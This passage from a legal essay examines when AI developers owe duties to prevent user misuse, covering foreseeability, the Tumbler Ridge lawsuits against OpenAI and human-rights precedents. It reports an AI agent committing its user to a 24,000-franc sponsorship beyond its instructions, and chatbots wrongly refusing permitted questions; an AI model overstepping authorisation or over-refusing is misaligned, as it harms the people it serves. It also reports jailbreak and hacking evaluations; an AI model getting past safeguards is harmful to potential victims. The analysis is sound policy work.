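Malaihollo and Lane treat foreseeability as a matter of degree, so the severity of a harm can compensate for weak evidence of it. A developer may therefore have to do more about a vague sign that someone is using a model to prepare a mass poisoning than about clear evidence that someone is using it to write fake restaurant reviews.

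Low probability is a poor reason to ignore a possible misuse when the harm could be enormous. A one in 10,000 chance that 10,000 people die amounts to one expected death, as does a certainty that one person dies. Courts do not calculate in this way, and nobody has reliable figures for most misuse, so the arithmetic is only a rough illustration.

The vulnerability of the victims also matters. Malaihollo and Lane find that the Inter-American Court of Human Rights is more willing to treat a risk as foreseeable when it threatens people who need special protection. A developer of an image model should expect to have to act on weaker signs of misuse when the people in the pictures may be children.

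Widespread harm can require a different kind of response from isolated harm. In *Özgür Gündem v. Turkey* (2000), a newspaper and its staff had suffered a long series of attacks. Prosecutors had ordered investigations case by case, and the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not enough. A developer is open to the same criticism if it closes fraudsters' accounts one at a time while the same fraud spreads through its service.

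The severity of a potential harm can make up for a lack of warning only to a limited extent. In *Cotton Field* the threatened harm was death and the victims were vulnerable, yet the judges did not hold Mexico responsible for failing to prevent the disappearances themselves. The severity of the danger to the public was not enough to make it a danger to three known people. The sliding scale therefore seems more useful for the general duty, where a developer decides how much to invest in safeguards before anyone in particular is at risk.

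Even there, some evidence is necessary. Otherwise a developer could be obliged to prevent any use of its model that someone can imagine, as long as the imagined harm is severe enough. Stoyanova notes that the European duties follow a principle of prevention, which covers risks that the state knew or should have known of, not the precautionary principle that Druzin and colleagues rely on.

### How precisely to describe the misuse

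Whether a misuse was foreseeable depends heavily on how specifically one describes it. The developer of a popular voice-cloning model can be practically certain that someone will use it for fraud, but could not predict that a particular customer would use it to take £4,000 from a retired couple in Leeds. Both descriptions can fit the same crime, so in court the couple would prefer the broad one and the developer the narrow one.

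Foreseeability should be judged using a description of the harm that is neither very broad nor very narrow. Every harm is foreseeable under a very broad description, because someone will eventually misuse almost anything, including a kitchen knife, and no harm is foreseeable under a very narrow one.

Lawyers who study AI agents have met the same problem. These systems carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or email. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. A developer could hardly have predicted that deal, but it could have predicted that agents would sometimes exceed their instructions.

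Yao takes seriously an argument by another legal scholar, Anat Lior, that such failures are foreseeable as a class even when single instances are not. Yao thinks this helps to show that the developer owed a duty of care, but does not settle how to divide the blame among the developer, the user and anyone else involved. To divide it, Yao would have courts use the interaction log to find the point at which the agent departed from what the user had authorised.

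Yao's agents did things their users had not asked for, whereas a model that helps a fraudster does what its user asked. The developer must still take care if that class of misuse is foreseeable. In a fraud case, the log can instead show whether the user stated a criminal purpose openly or hid it behind an innocent story.

The right level of description is probably the one that lets a developer choose a safeguard. "Misuse" is too vague for that, but "cloning a person's voice without consent to obtain money" is specific enough to suggest checking for consent. The developer did not need to foresee the couple's address or the day of the week, because neither would have changed the design of that check.

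Article 3(13) of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" fairly broadly, as using an AI system in a way that departs from its intended purpose but may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour" or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. The definition does not require the developer to foresee the particular user, victim or occasion. However, it is partly circular because it explains foreseeable misuse by foreseeable behaviour without specifying which behaviour is foreseeable.

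It also depends on the system having an intended purpose. A chemistry tutor has one, but a general-purpose model that writes poems, contracts and software hardly does. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act instead requires developers to assess "systemic risks". *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that a voluntary code of practice under the Act specifies four of these: help with cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Developers can no longer plausibly claim that the first three are unforeseeable as classes of misuse. The list is less useful for deciding whether a developer should foresee a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate, although that is also a familiar form of misuse.

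### From speculation to evidence

Developers use threat models and capability tests to investigate whether a particular model makes a type of misuse a serious danger. A threat model describes who might cause harm, what steps they would have to complete and where an AI model could help them. A capability test measures whether the model can provide that help.

OpenAI, for example, has defined in advance a "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. While developing its Astra model, OpenAI announced that early results were too strong to rule this level out. After that announcement, it could hardly have called serious hacking with Astra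 a remote possibility.

A large biology experiment had a much less dramatic result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the ordinary internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. Nobody taught the participants the techniques.

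The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), but none of these differences was statistically significant in the main analysis. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

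The trial gives some reason to doubt that the chatbots of mid-2025 gave beginners the skills of a virologist, but it does not show that the chatbots were harmless. The researchers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. So few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The tasks were also separate and simplified, and participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as a real attacker would. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. It is even less suitable as a defence for a developer releasing a model in late 2026, because models have improved so much since the trial.

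The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes hacking attacks by OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute gave the network stronger security than its earlier test networks and did not deliberately plant a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack took 5 hours 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing.

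The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9 points out that the results are also limited because no security team was defending the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. The absence of defenders may matter a great deal, because in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

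Switching the safeguards off is still sensible when the aim is to find out what they have to prevent. The tests show that a developer of such a model should expect intruders to want it and to benefit greatly if they get round its protections. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a reported espionage campaign in 2025 in which a group, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by saying that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

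The speed of the attacks also affects which duty is useful. A company that waits until a particular user poses a real and immediate risk may have only a few hours to notice it, so most of the protection has to be in place beforehand.

The evidence that misuse is foreseeable is strong for hacking and weaker for beginners building viruses. But an epidemic could kill so many people that, under the sliding scale, developers must still keep testing new models and take precautions in the meantime.

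### The chemistry tutor

Some misuse is hard to foresee because no single request looks harmful. Suppose a company offers schools a chemistry tutor built on a closed model. Over six weeks, one user asks which common substances are poisonous, how the body absorbs them and how doctors recognise poisoning. Each answer is correct, suitable for a student and available in a library, but together the answers are useful to someone who wants to kill a relative.

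The company can foresee this kind of misuse before release. Poisoning is an old crime, and splitting a suspicious request into innocent pieces is an obvious way to get past a filter that examines each message separately. Developers already take this problem seriously in other fields. When OpenAI prepared Astra, it made its safeguards better at assessing several conversations together, and it made the model refuse a wider range of risky hacking requests from accounts it considered higher risk. A tutor that can only assess one answer at a time would therefore be open to criticism under the general duty.

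The person-specific duty is harder to apply because monitoring may not show which users are dangerous. Suppose the AI tutor has a million users, ten of whom are planning a poisoning. A monitoring system flags nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag about 10,000 people, fewer than one in a thousand of whom are planning a poisoning. The company can be almost certain that the list includes at least one such person, but it has no good reason to suspect any particular student on it.

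A sequence of textbook questions is therefore not a real and immediate risk to anyone's life. It may justify a mild response that barely inconveniences an innocent student, such as more cautious answers about poisons or a closer look at the conversations. Reporting all 10,000 people to the police would be absurd. But if one of them then mentions her husband's life insurance and asks how much he would have to swallow, a particular man is in danger, and the company should act that day.

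## Knowledge: what a developer knows or should know about its users

A developer may have actual knowledge of a misuse, or only constructive knowledge, meaning it would have known if it had taken reasonable care to find out. For example, a woman might email a voice-cloning company to complain that a named customer is using her voice to defraud her parents. If an employee reads the email, the company has actual knowledge of the complaint. If the email sits unopened for a month because nobody checks the inbox, the company has constructive knowledge, since a careful company would have opened it.

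A developer that runs its own chatbot can store every conversation along with the user's account details. A developer that sells access through an API may see the requests, but only the deployer knows who typed them. When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it themselves, the developer cannot see who they are or what they use it for.

### A massacre without a warning

On the evening of 14 January 1990, about 60 armed men drove into the Colombian village of Pueblo Bello in two trucks. They belonged to a paramilitary group led by a rancher, Fidel Castaño, who blamed the villagers when guerrillas stole his cattle. They made the men of the village lie face down in the square, picked out 43 of them using a list, and drove them away, and all 43 ended up dead or missing.

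Colombia told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that its soldiers had been unaware of any specific danger to the village. The judges agreed that nobody had proved that the authorities knew the day, time or manner of the attack, or that the villagers had reported any threats. They accepted that a state has a duty to act only if it is aware of a real and imminent danger to a specific person or group and has a reasonable chance of preventing it. But they inferred Colombia's awareness from its decisions to outlaw paramilitary groups, set up new army brigades in the region and declare the area an emergency zone.

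Colombia added that it had no precise information about this group because its forces in the area were pursuing guerrillas. The judges replied that if the army had directed all its operations against guerrillas, it had neglected its duty to protect people from the paramilitaries.

*Pueblo Bello* is hard to reconcile with *Cotton Field*, in which Mexico knew that women in Ciudad Juárez were in danger but was not held responsible for failing to prevent three particular disappearances. The cases probably differ because Colombia had encouraged the creation of paramilitary groups and had then taken military charge of the area. Few developers will have done anything comparable for a gang of fraudsters, so *Pueblo Bello* does not mean that a developer who knows of a pattern of misuse always counts as knowing about each victim.

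If a company knows a user is dangerous, not knowing the date of the attack is a weak excuse. Having searched only for other kinds of misuse is also a weak excuse. A company that knows stalkers use its chatbot but looks only for hackers is partly responsible for not knowing about a particular stalker.

### What an authority should have known

Constructive knowledge is harder to define than actual knowledge. Stoyanova separates three questions a judge might ask about it, and finds that the European Court of Human Rights does not distinguish between them. The strictest is whether scientists could have foreseen the harm at the time, regardless of what state officials had read. The second is what the officials would have known if they had met their obligations, such as investigating complaints. The most lenient is whether they should have recognised the danger from the information they already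 had.

The voice-cloning company might pass the lenient test, because nobody had opened the email and so nobody had misread it. It would fail if the judge considered what it would have known had it done its job. Under the strictest test, it might be at fault even without a complaint if researchers had already published a reliable way to recognise fraudsters' accounts.

The fairest test for developers seems to be what the company would have known if it had done its job. The lenient test lets a company benefit from its own neglect, and the strict one could punish a small firm for missing an obscure paper. However, to decide what a company would have known, a judge must first decide how much it should have investigated. European judges disagreed about this kind of duty in *Talpis v. Italy* (2017), a domestic violence case. The majority could not say for certain that the victim had been at imminent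 risk, but held that the authorities should have assessed the danger. Judge Spano doubted that a failure to investigate could count as knowledge.

Stoyanova finds that judges expect a state to monitor inherently dangerous activities continuously, but also recognise that constant vigilance is expensive. By the same reasoning, a company should look much harder for people using its model to make biological weapons than for students using it to cheat in exams.

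### Whose knowledge counts in a company

Like any organisation, a state has no mind of its own. Stoyanova points out that judges therefore have to infer its knowledge from evidence such as letters, reports and permits. In *Cevrioğlu v. Turkey* (2016), a child drowned in a water-filled pit on a building site. Turkey argued that it could not have foreseen the accident because construction had only just begun, but the court answered that the authorities could be assumed to know about the site because they had issued the building permit.

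An AI company's first sign of misuse is often a flag from a classifier, a program that sorts messages into categories such as "violence". A flag alone is poor evidence that a user is dangerous, because the user may be writing a crime novel, but it is a reason for someone to review the messages. If a company leaves serious flags unread, a court could fairly treat the company as knowing what a competent reviewer would have found.

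The developer's legal position changes once a reviewer has read the conversation. Courts in many countries treat what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge. If an employee whose job is to assess threats concludes that a user is likely to shoot someone, the company knows both the facts and a trained person's opinion of them. If only executives' knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by keeping bad news from them.

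An executive may overrule the reviewer for good reasons. Reviewers make mistakes, which a more careful reading of the messages may reveal, and the law may limit sharing them. But the company still knows what the reviewer found, and a court would then have to decide whether overruling the reviewer was reasonable. The company could defend the decision more easily if the executive thought the threat was vague than if the executive wanted to avoid bad publicity.

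Victims should not have to prove which employee was at fault, since they can rarely see a company's internal messages. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights took the same approach to states in *Pueblo Bello*, holding that there was no need to identify the individual officials responsible.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small community in British Columbia, Canada. She then went to the local secondary school, where she shot dead five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured.

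OpenAI has admitted that Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT was concerning enough for the company to ban her account, according to Weichel's *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). According to one of the lawsuits, OpenAI's automated systems first flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" in June 2025, eight months before the shooting. OpenAI did not tell the police about the account, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the community for this. Van Rootselaar opened a second account and carried on using ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it did not know about the second account until after the shooting.

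The two sides disagree about how OpenAI made that decision. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that the company's Intelligence and Investigations team read the flagged conversations, found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The plaintiffs also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision.

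OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that neither politics nor public relations played any part. These denials concern who made the decision and why, but they do not settle whether the investigators recommended calling the police, which is more relevant to what OpenAI knew.

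Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April 2026, accusing them of failing to notify the police and of aiding and abetting the shooting. On 2 September, 30 more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, filed similar claims. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, blamed OpenAI for the new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). Mall reports in *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California* (2026) that the province announced its own lawsuit in California on 21 September.

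By then OpenAI had filed dozens of motions asking the California court to dismiss the victims' claims. It argued that British Columbia was the right place for a trial because the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental health treatment, gun regulation and schools, and because the witnesses and records were there. A judge could accept this argument without deciding whether OpenAI should have called the police. No court had ruled on the allegations when the province sued, and Altman's apology does not settle them, since a company can regret a decision that was reasonable at the time.

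### Applying the *Osman* test

The *Osman* test binds states, not OpenAI, but it helps identify which facts matter. Its first element is what the authorities knew or should have known at the time. In June 2025 OpenAI knew at least that someone had used ChatGPT in a way that justified a ban. If the plaintiffs are right about the investigators, it also knew that its own specialists considered the threat credible. If they are wrong, what OpenAI should have known depends on whether a careful reviewer would have reached that conclusion from the conversations.

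OpenAI denies that it had actual knowledge of the second account. Whether it had constructive knowledge depends on how easily it could have linked the two accounts. A ban achieves little if the user can return with a new email address, and OpenAI had a particular reason to watch for this user. But if she had used different details and a different device, even a diligent company might have missed her.

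The risk to life must also have been real and immediate. A "credible" threat seems real, but a shooting eight months later is harder to call immediate. In the Portuguese hospital case, the European judges found no immediate risk even though the gap was only 26 days. Even if Van Rootselaar's later conversations showed that an attack was getting closer, they would help the plaintiffs only if OpenAI should have found them.

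The test also requires that the authorities had identified the person at risk, or could have done so. The investigators' alleged finding refers to "real people" without naming them. The claim could still succeed. In *Bljakaj and Others v. Croatia* (2014), a mentally disturbed man killed his wife's lawyer after the police had had him under their control earlier that day. The judges held that Croatia should have protected the public from him, although nobody could have identified the lawyer as a target. This supports applying the duty to a developer that can identify a dangerous user but not the victim.

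Finally, the authorities must have failed to take reasonable steps within their powers. Calling the police was within OpenAI's power and would have taken almost no effort.

On the facts reported so far, a claim based on June 2025 would probably fail because the risk was not immediate, unless the conversations mentioned a time or place. OpenAI's stated policy has a similar weakness. The company says it notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", so a serious threat with no date may not qualify.

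### A gun left with its owner

Police in the Finnish town of Kauhajoki dealt with an uncertain threat of this kind in September 2008. On a Friday, someone told them about internet videos of a 22-year-old student firing a gun at a shooting range, posted with pictures of him holding a handgun and English texts about war and dying. The police had given him permission to buy a gun the month before. Officers discovered that he had also joined an online community named after the Columbine High School massacre. Several began to suspect that he might attack a school, because his clothes and gestures resembled those of a recent Finnish school killer. They obtained permission to seize his gun, but he had gone away for the weekend.

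Their superior, a detective chief inspector, had been off duty. On Monday he watched the videos and interviewed the student for about 15 minutes. The student said the texts were song lyrics. The inspector gave him a verbal warning and let him keep the gun. The next morning the student killed ten people at his college and then himself.

In *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020), relatives of people killed by a student argued before the European Court of Human Rights that the police should have stopped him. The judges found that there had been no real and immediate risk that the police knew or should have known about. The student had made no threats, and the judges saw a "substantial difference" between his cryptic posts and a mass killing. A Finnish court had thought it possible that he decided on the attack only after the police interviewed him. The judges therefore concluded that the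 police had no duty to protect the victims personally.

The judges still ruled against Finland. They reasoned that guns are inherently dangerous and that the authorities decide who may own one, so the police must intervene when they learn of facts that raise concrete doubts about an owner's fitness. Seizing the student's gun would have been an easy precaution, since Finnish law set a low threshold for it and it would hardly have interfered with his rights. The judges held that the police breached a "special duty of diligence" by leaving him the gun. They relied on the information the police had received, even though the inspector had not found it threatening.

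Judge Eicke dissented on this point. He accused the majority of using hindsight to write a rule that would have prevented this attack but that the police would struggle to apply elsewhere. He also pointed out that terrorists increasingly use vehicles and knives, so it was unclear how far a special duty for dangerous objects might extend.

The judges' approach is still attractive for AI companies because the evidence required depends on the measure. The Kauhajoki police could have temporarily taken the gun away without having to predict a massacre. Likewise, evidence too weak to justify calling the police could be enough for a company to suspend an account or restrict what a user can ask about weapons.

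OpenAI did more than the Finnish inspector, because it withdrew Van Rootselaar's access to its product. *Kotilainen* therefore supports a duty to make a ban effective more strongly than a duty to report the user. A report is more intrusive than a ban, since it passes on private conversations and may bring armed officers to the user's home. On the plaintiffs' account, however, OpenAI had better evidence than the Finnish police, who disagreed among themselves about how dangerous the student was.

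A chatbot differs from a gun in that most people use it for harmless purposes and it cannot be used to shoot anyone. In this respect it is more like the vehicles Judge Eicke mentions. A special duty would be easier to justify for a model that can break into company networks.

### The duty to warn

American law has a closer precedent than either European case. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university hospital that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then ordered no further action. No one warned Tarasoff, who was abroad, or her parents. Poddar killed her soon after she returned.

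People do not usually have a legal duty to control someone else's behaviour or warn others about it. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should determine, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. The court acknowledged the importance of confidentiality but said it must give way when disclosure is essential to prevent danger to others.

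The argument for extending this duty to a chatbot company is that people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell only a therapist, if anyone. The company may be the only one to learn of a threat, and the victim cannot take precautions without knowing about it. The burden of passing on the warning is very small compared with the loss of a life. The two cases are also similar in that a superior in Berkeley, and allegedly one at OpenAI, stopped the people who had taken the threat seriously.

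The main argument against applying *Tarasoff* to AI developers is that a company does not have a therapist's relationship with its users. A therapist meets patients, can question them and knows their history, whereas a company's employees do not read most conversations with its chatbot. The *Tarasoff* court relied on the standards of an established profession, and no comparable standards exist for judging from chat messages how dangerous someone is. Even therapists told the court that they could not predict violence reliably.

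California has also kept the duty narrow. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), its supreme court refused to require a warning about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. Under a 1985 statute, therapists could be liable for failing to warn only if the patient had communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Unless Van Rootselaar's conversations pointed to particular people or a particular school, a therapist who had heard the same things might have owed no duty to warn under these rules.

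Justice Mosk, who agreed with only part of the *Tarasoff* decision, would have imposed the duty only on therapists who had actually predicted violence, not on those who merely should have. This compromise may suit AI companies better. A company would have to warn someone once its own trained staff had concluded that a user was a serious danger, but not merely because an expert could later find warning signs in an unread conversation.

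### Rewarding companies that do not look

Such a rule could discourage companies from monitoring users' conversations. The plaintiffs' best evidence against OpenAI is that it flagged the account, reviewed it and allegedly received a recommendation to call the police. A competitor that never scanned its users' conversations would not have created this evidence.

In the most blatant cases, the law already treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The US Supreme Court did so in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), where a company had copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. This rule, known as wilful blindness, applies to someone who believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately avoids learning of it. A chatbot company would come close to wilful blindness if its managers expected to find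 users planning violence and switched off a violence classifier to avoid creating evidence.

A company that never built a classifier is harder to catch this way, because it may not have deliberately avoided anything. Constructive knowledge works better here. If a reasonable company would have scanned for signs of serious violence, a company that did not scan should be liable as if it had seen what the scan would have found. Stoyanova makes a similar argument for considering what a state would have learned by doing its job, because the state could otherwise use its own failure as an excuse.

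This does not remove the incentive completely. An internal message recommending a call to the police is much more persuasive in court than an expert's opinion about what a hypothetical reviewer would have written. Judges can reduce this disadvantage by giving credit for a sound process. A company that looked, had qualified people assess the threat and recorded sensible reasons for not reporting it should have a good defence, even if the user later killed someone. Laws could also require large chatbot companies to monitor for a short list of grave threats, so that none gains an advantage over competitors by not monitoring.

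Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. An outside inspector with access to flags and decisions could at least find out whether a company had set its classifiers to detect as little as possible.

### Private conversations and false reports

The opposite objection is that a duty to know about users would require developers to spy on them. People ask chatbots about their depression, their marriages and their violent fantasies. If they expect someone to read these conversations and call the police, some will stop asking, including people whom a calm answer might have helped.

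The European Court of Human Rights gave weight to a similar concern in *Kotilainen*. The victims' relatives argued that the police should have obtained the medical records of the student, who had been in treatment for severe depression and panic attacks. The court disagreed, saying that police access to such records "cannot be a matter of routine", partly because people who fear disclosure may avoid seeking a diagnosis. The need to see the records must arise from the facts known at the time. The court also declined to fault Finland for lacking a national system for local police forces to share information about old threats, although police elsewhere had learned in 2002 that the same student was planning a school shooting.

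False reports are the more practical problem. As with the chemistry tutor, most of the people a classifier flags will be innocent, and the question is how far human reviewers can correct this. Suppose that 100 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are planning serious violence. A classifier is 99% accurate in both directions, so it flags 99% of the planners and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else:

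| | Users | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Planning violence | 1,000 | 990 |
| Not planning violence | 99,999,000 | 999,990 |

The classifier flags about a million innocent people, and only around one flagged user in 1,000 is dangerous.

Human review helps a lot, but most reports to the police could still be false. If reviewers recognise 90% of the flagged planners and clear 99% of the innocent people, 891 planners and about 10,000 innocent people remain, so roughly eleven out of twelve reports would be false. Reviewers would have to clear 99.9% of the innocent people to bring this down to about half. All these figures are invented, and real planners may be rarer, which would make the results worse.

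The calculation is of little help in judging whether OpenAI should have reported Van Rootselaar. If the plaintiffs are right, specialists had already read the conversations and identified this account as a credible threat. The relevant figure would then be how often those specialists were right when they recommended a report, rather than the million innocent people in the example. OpenAI could estimate the specialists' accuracy from its past referrals if the police told it what they had found.

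A company can also limit the intrusion on users' privacy by scanning automatically for only a few grave dangers, letting reviewers read only the conversations around a flag, and deleting the flags that they clear. It can restrict or suspend an account on moderate evidence but call the police only when a trained reviewer finds signs of a real plan, such as a target, a weapon or a date. If a user asks how to get a rifle past the entrance of a named school, the reviewer should not need a date before calling the police.

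## Reasonable measures: how much prevention is enough for a closed model

A developer that knows of a misuse or should foresee it has to take reasonable steps against it, but as in *Osman*, the burden must not be impossible or disproportionate. Preventing all misuse of a popular chatbot would be impossible, because users keep finding new ways round safeguards and many harmful requests look innocent. Having an employee approve every answer would be disproportionate for a service that mostly helps people with homework and emails.

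Whether a burden is disproportionate depends partly on the company's capacity. A start-up with twelve employees cannot staff an investigations team day and night, while a company with billions in revenue can. But a small developer, like a poor state, should still meet a minimum, such as blocking sexual images of children and having someone read complaints. Lack of money is also a weaker excuse for a company than for a state, because a company can postpone a release until it can afford the safeguards, while a state has to deal with crime even when it has too few police officers.

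How much prevention is reasonable also depends on how severe the harm could be. Identity checks would be excessive for a model that writes wedding speeches, but modest for one that can break into company networks.

### From testing to reporting

A developer that runs its own model can act before release, during each conversation and after a misuse.

**Testing before release** shows what the model could help people do and how easily they could get past its safeguards. It takes staff time and may delay the release, and it prevents misuse only if the developer fixes what the testers find. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute said it had found universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. But finding them was becoming harder. When the institute compared two models released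 six months apart, its experts took about ten minutes to get past the older model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than seven hours to get past the newer model's. Seven hours of expert work would deter most casual users, though probably not a well-funded group.

**Training the model to refuse** adds almost nothing to the cost of each answer and covers subjects for which nobody has written a special filter, but skilled users can often get round it. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a version of Claude on 10,000 artificial prompts designed to extract dangerous information. When the model had no protection beyond its own training, 86% of the attempts succeeded. These were deliberate attacks, so the figure does not show how the model handled plain harmful requests.

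**Filtering inputs and outputs** means running separate classifiers that check what the user asks and what the model answers. These filters cut the success rate in the same test to 4.4% but required 23.7% more computing. In a sample of real conversations, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak.

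*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later Anthropic system that runs a check requiring little computing on every exchange and a more intensive one only on suspicious exchanges. Filtering took a fortieth of the computing that a single-stage version used, and the system refused only 0.05% of real traffic. OpenAI reported in 2025 that a monitor for its o3 and o4-mini models would have blocked 98.7% of the conversations about biological threats that its testers had marked as unsafe. It acknowledged that the test did not cover people who try again after a refusal.

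Filters can block help with biological and chemical weapons much more easily than help with fraud, because few innocent people need detailed instructions for making such weapons. A fraud filter has to distinguish a fraudster's email from a bank's.

**Verifying customers** discourages people who do not want to be identified, and lets a developer give trusted users more help than anonymous ones. In 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued ID before they could use some of its models through the API. These checks burden people who lack documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as dissidents. They do little to stop criminals who have a clean record or a stolen passport.

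Monitoring accounts can reveal misuse that isn't visible in a single message, but it reduces users' privacy. It often detects misuse only after some harm has occurred. In the espionage campaign that used Claude, Anthropic noticed the suspicious activity in September 2025, but the attackers had targeted about 30 organisations and got into a few.

**Suspending accounts** takes little effort, although a mistaken suspension can cut a business off from software it depends on. A suspended user may also open another account, as Jesse Van Rootselaar did. Suspension is still valuable because filters are weak against repeated attempts. Suppose each attempt to get past a filter has a 4.4% chance of success, independent of the others. Someone who makes 50 attempts then has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 20% if the developer closes the account after five. Real attempts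 are not independent, because people learn from failure, but the example shows why a developer should not judge a filter only by how often it stops a single attempt.

The main advantage of running a model as a service is that the developer can **correct the model** for every user at once by retraining it, adding a filter or withdrawing a feature. Corrections take engineers' time, and a hurried one may make the model worse at harmless tasks.

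**Reporting incidents** to the police, the victims or other developers can stop a misuser who has moved to another service. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Like monitoring, reporting can create evidence against the company, so developers will probably report too little unless they are required to.

### Wrongful refusals

The burden of a safeguard includes its effects on innocent users. If a service handles 100 million conversations a day, a refusal rate of 0.38% means 380,000 refusals and a rate of 0.05% means 50,000. Some of the refused requests are harmful, but others come from people like a nurse asking about overdoses, or a woman asking how a jealous husband might be tracking her phone.

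BSR, a consultancy that advises companies on sustainability and human rights, treats these refusals as a human rights problem in their own right. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain why a racial slur is offensive because the question contains the slur. The filter is meant to protect people from discrimination, but it restricts the user's access to information, which is part of freedom of expression.

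A company's refusal is not state censorship, and the user can often find the answer elsewhere. But if a law required developers to install a filter, the state would have to justify the restriction. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies also have a responsibility to respect freedom of expression.

BSR suggests settling these conflicts by asking, as human rights courts do, whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, is necessary and avoids discrimination, whether a less intrusive measure would work, and whether the core of the restricted right can survive in another form. Blocking every conversation that mentions an overdose, for example, has a legitimate aim but is broader than necessary. The chatbot could instead explain the warning signs and tell the user to call an ambulance, while declining to work out a fatal dose. OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-5 in 2025, training it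 to give the most helpful answer that was still safe. Earlier training had taught models either to comply or to refuse.

Lawsuits could push developers towards refusing too much. A murdered man's family may sue over a harmful answer, but a nurse is unlikely to sue because a model refused to answer a question. A court that counts only the harm a filter might have prevented, and not the useful answers it would have blocked, would overestimate how much filtering is reasonable.

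### The Grok affair

Elon Musk's company xAI develops the chatbot Grok, which is built into his social network, X. In the winter of 2025–26, people used Grok to make sexual images of women and children from ordinary photographs. Because xAI ran the model itself, it could have used any of the measures above.

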